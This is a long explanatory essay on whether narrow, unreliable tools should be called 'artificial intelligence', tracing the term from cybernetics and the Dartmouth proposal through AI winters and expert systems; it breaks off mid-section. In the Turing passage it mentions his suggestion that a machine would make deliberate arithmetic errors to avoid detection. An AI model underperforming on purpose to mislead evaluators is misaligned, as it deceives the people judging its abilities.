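# Should narrow and unreliable tools be called "artificial intelligence"?

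## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a research field that dates from the 1950s. It is now also the everyday name for a wide range of software, and people disagree about how much of that software deserves the name. They disagree most about tools that do one job, assist a person, and look intelligent but give unreliable results.

The word "unreliable" covers a wide range of cases. In May 2025 the Utah Court of Appeals ruled on a petition that cited *Royer v. Nelson*, a case ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, lists a penalty of 1,000 dollars and notes that an unlicensed law clerk had run the query and that neither lawyer reviewed the petition before filing it. Invented citations also appear in scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked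 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They used the share of untraceable references from the years before chatbots as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess. They estimated that papers in four research archives contained 146,932 invented citations in 2025, with the last four months projected.

At the other end, software agents running on Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with every step checked by a computer, in 2026. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem on paper in the 1990s. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for the job, reports 11 days of work, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

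People call both ChatGPT and the Fermat agents AI. The main component of both is a large language model, so nobody can tell them apart by their underlying technology.

### Narrow, assistive, unreliable

Complaints about "narrow, unreliable tools" combine several distinct properties. A narrow tool is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. Narrowness comes in degrees. Erler and Müller (2025) point out in *AI as IA* that the chess computer Deep Blue was narrower than AlphaZero, a later program that plays chess, Go and shogi. General-purpose models are at the other end of the scale, because people can use a single trained model for many unrelated tasks.

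An assistive tool is a system whose output a person should check or act on. Whether a tool is assistive depends at least as much on how a workplace uses it as on the software. For example, a credit score is assistive when a loan officer weighs it against other information, but not when the bank's computer rejects applicants on the score alone.

Reliability is how often a system gives correct results in the conditions where people use it. A tool that does well on its maker's test data can do badly on a different population or kind of question.

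A tool can have one of these properties without the others. A pocket calculator is very narrow and almost never wrong. Legal research databases that draft answers from a store of real cases are narrow and assistive, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found that they invented content at rates of 17 to 33 percent. The chatbot in the Utah case was not narrow. Anyone who wants to withhold the name "AI" from a tool therefore has to say which property disqualifies it, since narrowness would exclude Deep Blue and unreliability would exclude ChatGPT when it makes mistakes.

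### How the programs work

In a rule-based program, people write the rules. The author of a rule-based spam filter, for instance, lists suspicious words and decides how many of them send a message to the junk folder. In machine learning, people supply examples and a procedure for adjusting numbers. To train a spam filter this way, the procedure runs over thousands of messages that someone has already labeled as spam or not, and changes the weight of each word until the filter's output mostly matches the labels. People don't write the resulting rule directly, and in a large model they can't easily read it.

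A language model is machine learning applied to text. Training adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and, in recent models, to work through a problem at length before answering. To produce an answer, the software predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The prediction step doesn't test whether a sentence is true, so the model can describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one. Developers often connect the model to other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator. When the model can call those programs repeatedly and choose its next step from the results, developers call the whole system an agent.

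Six systems cover most of the ground between the simplest and the most capable things that anyone has proposed to call AI.

A household thermostat compares the temperature in a room with the setting on its dial. It switches the heating on when the room is slightly colder than the setting and off once the room is warm enough.

A classic chess program chooses its moves by a method called minimax. It lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores the final positions with a formula for things like material and king safety. Working backwards from those scores, it takes the highest on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of +3 and −5, while move B allows replies that lead to +1 and 0. The program plays B, because a competent opponent would answer A with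 the reply that leads to −5. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on a very fast search of this kind.

Logistic regression is a statistical method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. A lender might score the risk of default as z = −3 + 0.8 × the number of missed payments (these weights are made up), then convert z into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Two missed payments give z = −1.4 and a risk of about 20 percent, while five give z = 1 and a risk of about 73 percent. In practice, lenders estimate the weights from past records, so the method fits the description of machine learning above, although statisticians were using it long before the present AI boom.

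ELIZA is a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains its rules. Some swap pronouns and add a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" comes back as "What makes you think I hate you?" Others fire on a keyword: after "everybody", the program can ask whom in particular the user has in mind. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns statements back into questions, a setting in which a program needs almost no knowledge of the world. (Users' reactions to it alarmed him.)

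A language-model research assistant takes a question, searches the web, and writes an answer with citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten such products, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses the products cited were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a link-checking tool of 83 lines of code, confirmed broken addresses fell below 1 percent. This is a partial repair, because a working link does not show that the page supports the claim. But it is a problem for using reliability to decide what counts as AI, because adding a link checker would then bring the same model closer to qualifying.

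A proof-finding agent joins a general-purpose model to Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. The model drafts a proof, Lean accepts it or reports where it fails, and the model tries again. The model need not be specialised; *Ax-Prover* (2025) works with existing frontier models. Large projects also need organisation. Anthropic reports that its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project, and that it succeeded with a platform that mapped the dependencies between theorems. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the title.

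The three properties fall differently on each system:

| System | How narrow | Does a person check or act on the output? | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One task | No, it switches the heating itself | High |
| Minimax chess program | One game | Not during a game; yes when a player uses it for study | High in the strongest programs |
| Logistic-regression risk score | One prediction | Often, though some institutions automate the decision | Depends on the data and the population |
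| ELIZA | One style of conversation | No | Hard to define, since its replies have no correct answer |
| Research assistant | One kind of task, on any subject | Yes, or at least someone should | Mixed |
| Proof-finding agent | General-purpose model, here doing mathematics | Lean checks the proof; a person checks the statement | Very high for proofs that pass |

The last row has changed quickly. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had found a "blowup" in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof passed a check in Lean, though a dispute over credit continues. Such work does not always come from specialised systems. OpenAI attributes its disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry to a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. Invented court cases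 also kept appearing over the same period. Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 12, 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. These counts rise with use and with judges' vigilance, so they are not an error rate, but they do show that unreliable output remains an everyday problem.

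### Four things "AI" can name

Part of the disagreement comes from people using "AI" to mean different things. It can refer to a research field, which has its own journals and conferences going back to 1969. The field took its name from a 1955 funding proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. In this sense, a system counts as AI because of who studies it and why, so a failed experiment counts as much as a successful one.

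"Artificial intelligence" can also name a set of techniques. Erler and Müller list machine learning, search, logic programming, probabilistic reasoning and expert systems, and add that engineers also use many of these methods outside AI research. They think the meaning has been shifting from the research programme towards the methods since about 2010, when "AI" became a buzzword. In this sense, minimax search is clearly AI, and logistic regression arguably is too.

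A third use of the term refers to a level of ability. Someone who says that a chatbot "isn't real AI" usually means that it falls short of some standard, perhaps the one that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set in 1976, "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as an example of a demanding standard. Deep Blue falls far short of it, although it counts as AI by both field and technique.

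Companies also use the term "AI" to sell products. O'Shaughnessy (2022) observes in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that companies market some products as AI that their own engineers would describe as "classic statistical methods". EPIC, a US privacy organisation, calls "AI" a marketing term and prefers "automated systems" for the whole group. Willison (2024), in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks many marketers and executives choose the label because laypeople misunderstand it, though he also thinks much of the deception is unintentional.

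Speakers switch between these senses without noticing. A vendor can truthfully say that a product uses AI because it contains a logistic regression, and leave the buyer to infer how capable it is. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, distinguish several problems with the term that allow this. It doesn't pick out a single class of objects, experts haven't agreed on the conditions for counting as AI, and the things people call AI may have no common nature. They add that "AI" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, because the label gives a product prestige and suggests that it is sophisticated. This partly explains why the argument over the term is heated.

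### Three positions, and what would count as a reason

Supporters of broad use call any system AI, however limited, if it does a task that people think needs intelligence or uses techniques from AI research. Supporters of restricted use keep the term for systems that meet a stricter requirement, such as generality, learning or real understanding. A third group would drop the term wherever possible and name the system instead.

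People who know the technology well hold each position. The software developer Simon Willison settled on the broad use in 2024, and in a follow-up post, *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, he called this a personal decision and apologised for pressing it on others. Michael I. Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, objected in 2021 that the systems of the day were not intelligent (Mind Matters, *AI Researcher*, 2021). Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, announced that the privacy centre she directs at Georgetown Law would stop using the term. Wood and colleagues want debates about military systems to avoid it as far as possible.

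What people write and say shows how they use the term "artificial intelligence", but how they should use it is a matter for decision. Existing usage is relevant because a writer who departs from it has to explain the departure every time, though it is not enough to decide the question. The literal meaning of "intelligence" is also less decisive than it seems. Physicists kept the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they learned that atoms can be split.

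Better reasons for choosing one use of the term over another concern the consequences. Leading buyers or patients to expect abilities that a system lacks counts against a use. A use is more helpful when the things it groups together are alike enough for a finding about one to hold for the rest. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) criticises the catch-all "AI" for making a translation program and a dialogue system look like the same technology, with the same costs and faults.

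A lawmaker judges a definition by which harms it covers. O'Shaughnessy describes the algorithm that British regulators used in 2020 to assign school grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. It used decades-old statistical methods, so a rule written only for complex modern systems would not have covered it. In New York City, by contrast, an agency objected that a task force's definition of "automated decision systems" was so broad that it might include spreadsheet formulas. O'Shaughnessy concludes that no single definition suits every purpose and that each policy needs one fitted to its aim. If so, a legislator and an advertising regulator could define "artificial intelligence" differently and both be right.

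## What the founding documents say, from cybernetics to the Dartmouth workshop

Some people look to the field's origins to settle what "artificial intelligence" should cover, but they disagree about when it began. One candidate is cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. The other is a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, whose organisers put "artificial intelligence" in its title. The choice matters because a thermostat is a textbook example of cybernetics, while the Dartmouth organisers wanted machines that use language and solve problems that only people could solve at the time.

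### Feedback and purpose

Cybernetics grew out of the study of feedback. A household thermostat is a simple example. If it is set to 20 °C and its sensor reads 18 °C, it switches the heating on. It keeps comparing new readings with the setting until the room reaches 20 °C, then switches the heating off. Engineers call this negative feedback because each correction works against the error, which is the gap between the reading and the setting. A timer that heats the house from six to eight every morning has no such loop. If somebody leaves a window open, the timer still stops at eight, while the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer, although it has no information about the window.

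The strength of each correction also matters. If a system can both heat and cool, and changes the temperature at each step by k times the remaining error, the new error is (1 − k) times the old one. With k = 0.5, an error of 2 degrees shrinks to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. With k = 2.5, it goes from 2 to −3, then 4.5, then −6.75, so the room swings between too hot and too cold by increasing amounts.

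Wiener saw the same patterns in people. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which he wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow, describes patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand overshoots, corrects too far and swings more and more widely until the water spills. The three men proposed calling behaviour "teleological", the philosophers' word for goal-directed, when negative feedback controls it. In that sense a torpedo that steers itself towards a target has a purpose, unlike a clock. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, a Rockefeller Foundation grant supported Wiener and Rosenblueth's joint study of feedback loops in the human body, and the work led Wiener to speculate more widely about machines and living things. His book *Cybernetics* came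 out in 1948.

One objection is that a thermostat's purpose belongs to whoever set the dial. The 1943 paper partly answers this by distinguishing a gun, which serves the purpose of the person aiming it, from a torpedo that steers itself. However, someone also chose the torpedo's target. Feedback explains how a machine keeps to a goal but leaves open whether the goal is in any sense the machine's own.

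The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a more adaptable device, the homeostat, which he described to the Dartmouth group in July 1956. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Grace Solomonoff, draws on notes taken by two listeners. The homeostat had four linked units, each with a magnetic needle that stayed near the centre while the machine was stable. If a needle swung out to its stop, the machine kept changing the connections between the units until it was stable again. The listeners also noted its faults. It did not store earlier solutions, so after learning to handle one situation and then another, it took just as long to relearn the first. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units.

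### Turing's replacement for "can machines think?"

Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it in that form. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* quotes his reason. If ordinary use fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll would settle the question, which he thought absurd.

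Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Anyone can count the wrong guesses without first agreeing on what thinking is or looking for it inside the machine. Typing also hides voices and appearances, so a machine doesn't lose for lacking a human body.

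Turing's imitation game is a demanding test of breadth because the interrogator may ask about anything. His sample questions call for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, so a program that could do only one of these would soon fail.

The imitation game is a poor test of accuracy. In Turing's example, a player asked to add 34957 and 70764 waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing later suggests that a machine built for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. A calculator's reliability would therefore be a disadvantage, while a player could invent a plausible fact without penalty if the interrogator couldn't check it.

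### The proposal of 1955

In a document dated August 31, 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on "artificial intelligence". They titled the document *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). They planned for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College, where John McCarthy taught mathematics. Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information. The four asked for $13,500. Robert Morison, a director at the foundation, called the project "a modest gamble" and offered $7,500.

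The proposal rests on the conjecture that people could, at least in principle, describe learning and every other feature of intelligence so exactly that a machine could simulate it. Because the conjecture covers each feature separately, someone could confirm part of it by simulating one feature, without building a machine that had all the others. It contains no test for deciding whether a given machine is intelligent. Bender, who considers the name a marketing term from its first use, objects that by using the word "conjecture", the four avoided defending the idea or defining "intelligence". Grant applicants may reasonably assume the hypothesis they want to investigate, but Bender is right that the four left the central word undefined.

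The Dartmouth proposal listed seven topics: how to program existing computers, how to make a computer use language, "neuron nets", how to measure the amount of calculation a problem needs, self-improvement, forming abstractions, and the role of randomness in creativity. According to the proposal, computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but the main obstacle was that people did not know how to write the programs.

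The four also speculate, under the heading of self-improvement, about what "a truly intelligent machine" would do. As *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out, they move from machines that simulate intelligence to machines that have it, without arguing for the step. The phrase is useful to supporters of restricted use because it implies that a machine could do some of what the proposal describes without being truly intelligent.

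Each organiser also attached a research plan, and three of these plans deal with error or with what counts as success. Shannon wanted to study how to compute reliably with unreliable components. Minsky described training a machine by trial and error, and wanted to judge it by what it achieved in its environment, because he considered right-looking output too weak a standard. Rochester observed that a faulty computer usually produces something quite unreasonable, while someone who is half asleep or slightly drunk says things that almost make sense. He suspected that such human slips might even help people to be original. By his comparison, a chatbot that makes up a convincing court case fails more like a person than like a 1950s computer. But none of the four organisers made reliability a condition for using the name "artificial intelligence".

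### A definition from a mailing list

A definition often quoted from the 1955 proposal was almost certainly written in 1956. It says that the artificial intelligence problem is to make a machine act "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The sentence appears at the end of one version of the document, in a list of interested people that mentions some who "participated in or visited" the workshop, which had not yet happened in 1955. Grace Solomonoff dates McCarthy's list to September 1956. She quotes the sentence as part of the proposal, but adds in a footnote that it was not in the copy belonging to Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants. It is also missing from the main text that *AI Magazine* reprinted in 2006.

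McCarthy began the sentence with "For the present purpose", and his purpose was to tell 47 researchers who else wanted to receive papers on the subject. The sentence is therefore good evidence of how he explained the topic to colleagues in 1956, but only weak evidence that he meant it as a lasting definition.

The sentence states an appearance criterion, under which a system counts as AI if its behaviour looks intelligent to people, regardless of how it works or what else it can do. People call a strong checkers player intelligent without asking about the player's other talents, so a checkers program can qualify too. The criterion also doesn't specify an error rate, and a reader might well have called whoever wrote the Utah petition intelligent until somebody looked up the citations.

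A defender could reply that people stop calling someone intelligent if they are usually wrong. That sets a minimum level of competence, but a loose one that depends on impressions and on whether anyone checks. The criterion can also be too broad. People admire someone who multiplies ten-digit numbers in their head, so on a literal reading a pocket calculator is AI.

According to the notes on his workshop talk, Ashby stressed that a simple machine can seem extraordinary to someone who studies only its behaviour, because part of the mechanism is hidden. If so, two observers could apply the 1956 definition to the same machine and disagree because only one of them had seen the whole mechanism.

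### What the workshop worked on

The workshop ran for about eight weeks. Solomonoff's account describes three to eight people coming on a typical day, which does not resemble a founding assembly. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. McCarthy tried to interest the others in chess as a joint project, but Minsky strongly opposed it, several others were lukewarm, and the group never took it up.

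Most participants worked on narrow problems such as checkers, chess, logic and plane geometry. Ray Solomonoff disliked this and complained that his colleagues spent too much effort on difficulties peculiar to one set of problems. He wanted to work lightly on many problems that people can solve and find out what they had in common. In his closing notes, he conceded that "[t]hese guys may eventually invent a T.M." (a thinking machine) simply by taking on more and more interesting special problems. People working under the name "artificial intelligence" therefore already disagreed about narrow and general approaches in the first summer.

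McCarthy recalled that only two projects had results from running programs: Arthur Samuel's work at IBM on learning in checkers, and the Logic Theorist of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes Simon's announcement of the program in early 1956: "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." Simon was describing a program for a single kind of task. Haigh adds that people had been using such language even more freely. The popular book *Giant Brains* (1949) treated every digital computer as a thinking machine, on the grounds that switches and neurons do the same things.

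### Why McCarthy chose the name

McCarthy gave more than one explanation for the name "artificial intelligence". One that does not involve Wiener appears in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), which he wrote from memory. There he traces the name to a book he had edited with Shannon. McCarthy wanted papers about machine intelligence, but Shannon insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, and many of the papers that arrived struck McCarthy as pedestrian. For the summer project, he decided "to nail the flag to the mast".

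The better-known explanation of the name is in McCarthy's hostile review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays about the field. He wrote that he chose the name partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The file of McCarthy's draft is dated July 1988, some 33 years after he chose the name.

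The two explanations are compatible, but the one about *Automata Studies* has better support. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed the founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), had already reported that story, and the 1955 proposal confirms that McCarthy and Shannon were editing a volume on automata at the time. The proposal doesn't mention cybernetics, which fits a wish to avoid the subject and a lack of interest in it equally well.

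The lists of names are more informative. McCarthy and Shannon suggested Ashby to the foundation in June 1955. Bigelow, who had written the 1943 paper about purpose with Wiener, came to the workshop and gave a talk, as did Ashby. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, another leading cybernetician, also attended. All three are on McCarthy's 1956 mailing list, and Wiener is not. These records fit McCarthy's remark about Wiener himself well, but they fit a clean break with cybernetics less well. Kline (2011), working from unpublished archives in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise calls the relationship between the fields complex. McCarthy would have had to accept checking his account against such records, since in the same review he scolded a historian of the workshop for neglecting the proposal and the foundation's memoranda.

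Other people at the workshop resisted the name. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (2025) reprints passages from McCorduck and from Margaret Boden's history of cognitive science that list cybernetics, automata studies, machine intelligence and complex information processing as alternatives. Shannon had found anything other than "automata" too flashy for the book. Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing" and kept it for some years. Modesty can hardly have been their only motive, given Simon's announcement about the thinking machine. McCorduck reports that some of the original participants still objected to "artificial intelligence" when she wrote. McCarthy, whose side had won the dispute, said in 1987 that the organisations that held out longest against the name "didn't contribute much to the subject".

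### Can the origins decide the question?

The three starting points would count very different things as AI. If AI began with cybernetics, then thermostats, homeostats and self-steering torpedoes are central cases. A finished credit-scoring model is a doubtful one, since it computes a number and gets no feedback from the result. Cybernetics also gives more weight to performance than the Dartmouth definition does, because a controller is interesting only if it holds its target. Someone who wants AI to mean systems that work might find this attractive, but would have to accept some very narrow devices as AI.

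Turing's game, by contrast, favours systems that can converse about anything, whether or not what they say is true, and a chess program could not win it. The Dartmouth papers cover both kinds of system, as well as theorem provers and neural networks, because they describe a research programme with many parts.

Neural networks are hard to assign to either cybernetics or artificial intelligence alone. *Intelligence is not Artificial* argues that the field never needed a new name after Wiener's, and that neural networks belong historically to cybernetics. This has some support, since McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who did early work on them, belonged to Wiener's circle. But "neuron nets" are also the third topic in the Dartmouth proposal, which cites McCulloch and Pitts. Today's language models are large neural networks, so they can be traced back to either field.

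The first use of the phrase is no easier to rely on. Language Log cites a 1792 commentary on Euclid in which "artificial intelligence" means something like expert understanding. A commenter there adds a 1951 science-fiction story about a robot with "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". Following the earliest use in the modern sense would therefore favor the restricted use, but the authority for it would be a story in a pulp magazine.

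The founders intended different things, which makes it hard to appeal to their intentions. McCarthy wanted a grand name, though Shannon disliked such names. Ray Solomonoff wanted generality, while most of the others were content with board games and proofs. McCarthy later defended the name because it expressed the field's long-term goal. On that reading, the checkers program was a step towards artificial intelligence but not yet an example of it. This is a respectable argument for restricting the term, but it rests on one founder's view, and Simon was already using "thinking machine" for a program he had just written.

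The founders' usage would not bind later speakers even if the founders had all agreed. The Dartmouth proposal uses "automatic calculator" for what is now called a computer, and nobody feels obliged to keep that term. The founding documents are more useful for correcting mistaken history. Anyone who claims that "AI" originally meant only machines with human-level abilities has to explain why the first people to work under the name spent their summer on checkers and geometry. The claim that any clever program would have satisfied the founders is hard to reconcile with the phrase "truly intelligent machine" and the ambition to simulate every feature of intelligence. Haigh warns that people who look for AI's roots tend to treat one part of its past as the whole.

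Turing's paper is hard to treat as a founding text because few of the founders seem to have known it. McCarthy recalled asking a panel of pioneers in about 1979 which of them had read it early in their AI work, and none said they had. In the paper, Turing refused to let a poll decide whether machines think, but he predicted that by the end of the century usage would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

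## How the use of the word changed after 1956

At the end of the twentieth century, many companies and researchers were avoiding the phrase "artificial intelligence", although Turing had predicted that people would by then talk freely about thinking machines. The phrase returned in the 2010s, mostly as a name for neural networks, which the AI textbooks of the 1980s had left out.

Historians came to this subject late, as *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023) points out, so the history of the name still depends heavily on one of them, Thomas Haigh. He trained in AI in the early 1990s before turning to history, and traced the name from 1955 to the present in five columns for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

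### The first programs

The Logic Theorist, the program that Simon announced in 1956, treated proving a theorem as a search. It could apply various operations to the starting formulas, and each operation produced new formulas to which it could apply more, so the possibilities branched like a tree. The program used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to drop unpromising branches.

Simon thought that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem, but not when it processed a payroll or solved a differential equation numerically. In *Conjoined Twins*, Haigh (2023) considers this belief important in shaping the field. AI researchers took on tasks that people were good at and that nobody yet knew how to program. Haigh points out the odd consequence that AI shrinks whenever ordinary programming improves.

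*Computers and Thought*, an influential 1963 collection, divided the field into game playing, theorem proving, answering questions in ordinary language, pattern recognition, learning and decision making. Most researchers specialised in particular techniques, so most of their programs were narrow. They also excluded some methods that would seem to qualify as AI. Linear programming, for example, finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a nutritional standard. It can handle planning problems far too large to search in full, but it belonged to operations research and nobody called it AI.

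For a while, people stopped calling neural networks artificial intelligence. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a neural network machine from the late 1950s, learned by adjusting its weights until its outputs fitted the sample images. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. The major textbooks of the following years covered only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Haigh (2024) notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. A student who relied on it could reasonably have concluded that neural networks, on which ChatGPT was later built, were not part of AI.

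The same textbooks described at length SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote for his thesis in 1971. A user typed commands and questions in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and the program moved the blocks and replied. Winograd later said that the famous demonstration dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably, even with the blocks. SHRDLU was therefore narrow and unreliable, and teachers used it as a standard example of AI for decades.

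### Two hostile reports and a disputed winter

AI researchers had promised much more than programs that could move blocks. In 1960 Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations. Most of the money for AI research came from a few government agencies, and some of these agencies began to doubt that they would get what they had paid for.

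In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on machine translation. American funding for the subject then largely stopped.

The applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote the other report, published in 1973, for Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh (2023) says in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and research on how brains work, but he opposed funding an ambitious science of machine intelligence that would unite them. Haigh draws on the historian Jon Agar, who argues that AI researchers had benefited from blurring these categories because it let them present a narrow achievement as a step towards general intelligence.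 It also left them open to criticism when somebody asked for evidence of the connection.

Lighthill's objection resembles the present argument about the word. He doubted whether useful narrow tools added up to something that deserved a grander name. He did not object to the tools themselves, which he would presumably have classed as automation.

Many histories say that these reports helped cause an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and confidence, between 1974 and 1980. Haigh thinks there was no general collapse. SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing in general can't explain the rise. Using Google's Ngram Viewer, Haigh also found that "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books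 through the 1970s, while "cybernetics" and "automata" declined.

These figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but weak evidence about funding. Someone could join SIGART without having a grant, and Haigh accepts that the most famous laboratories may well have suffered. The US Congress created a separate problem for them in 1973 by barring the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. Word counts also mix complaints about AI with praise, and they don't show which programs a writer meant.

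### Expert systems and the winter of the late 1980s

By the 1970s many researchers had concluded that programs needed knowledge as well as clever reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford built programs that held the knowledge of specialists in a narrow area. Dendral worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin diagnosed blood infections. Such programs became known as expert systems.

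To make an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules. For example, a rule for assembling computers might require a second cabinet for any order with more than four disk drives (an invented example). The engineer loaded the rules into a program that could chain them together, ran it on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

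The best-known commercial example was XCON, which turned customers' orders to the computer manufacturer DEC into detailed configurations. It started with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than 40 million dollars a year. XCON was a very narrow program, and its success encouraged other companies to set up their own AI groups.

Even during this boom, according to Haigh, promoters often offered the brand "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". By the late 1980s, the two phrases were equally common in the Ngram data.

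The boom worried some who were benefiting from it. At the American AI association's 1984 meeting, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which military projects failed, start-ups closed and money disappeared. Then, he said, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He said some people were calling this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

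Much of it happened by the end of the decade. Customers discovered that systems meant to replace scarce experts needed new experts to maintain them. In 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few companies could afford that. In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator also treats the period as a boom and bust, and adds that such busts damage research funding as well as commercial investment.

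### The years when people avoided the name

People often renamed their work instead of changing it. According to Haigh (2024), in *Between the Booms*, companies in the 1990s kept automating decisions with coded rules but called the result "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999. By 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in the Ngram data as at its peak.

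Whether speech recognition was called AI depended little on the subject matter. The Pentagon's research agency classed its 1970s speech programme as AI, while a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek worked on the same problem without using the label. Jelinek's group gave up trying to write down the rules of English and instead calculated how likely each word was to follow another, using a large body of text that included 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case against IBM. The system could then choose the more likely word when the sound was ambiguous. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence.

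By the 1990s, neural networks were useful again. Bell Labs used them to read handwritten digits, and from 1996 commercial cheque-processing machines used its method. People in the field usually called this work machine learning or pattern recognition. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011 and invited machine-learning specialists to help choose its papers, few were interested.

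The name had become a liability mainly for people who needed investors, customers or grants, and AI kept its place in university teaching. The ACM's 1968 model curriculum had offered AI as an advanced elective. The 1991 version, published when the commercial bust was well under way, made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for all computer science students, although with only nine hours of lectures. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared afterwards. The decline may also have been partly local, since South Korean publications and funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

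### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a method AI once it works and people understand it. Route-finding is a clear example. In 1968, a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A* ("A star"), a method it had developed to plan paths for a robot named Shakey.

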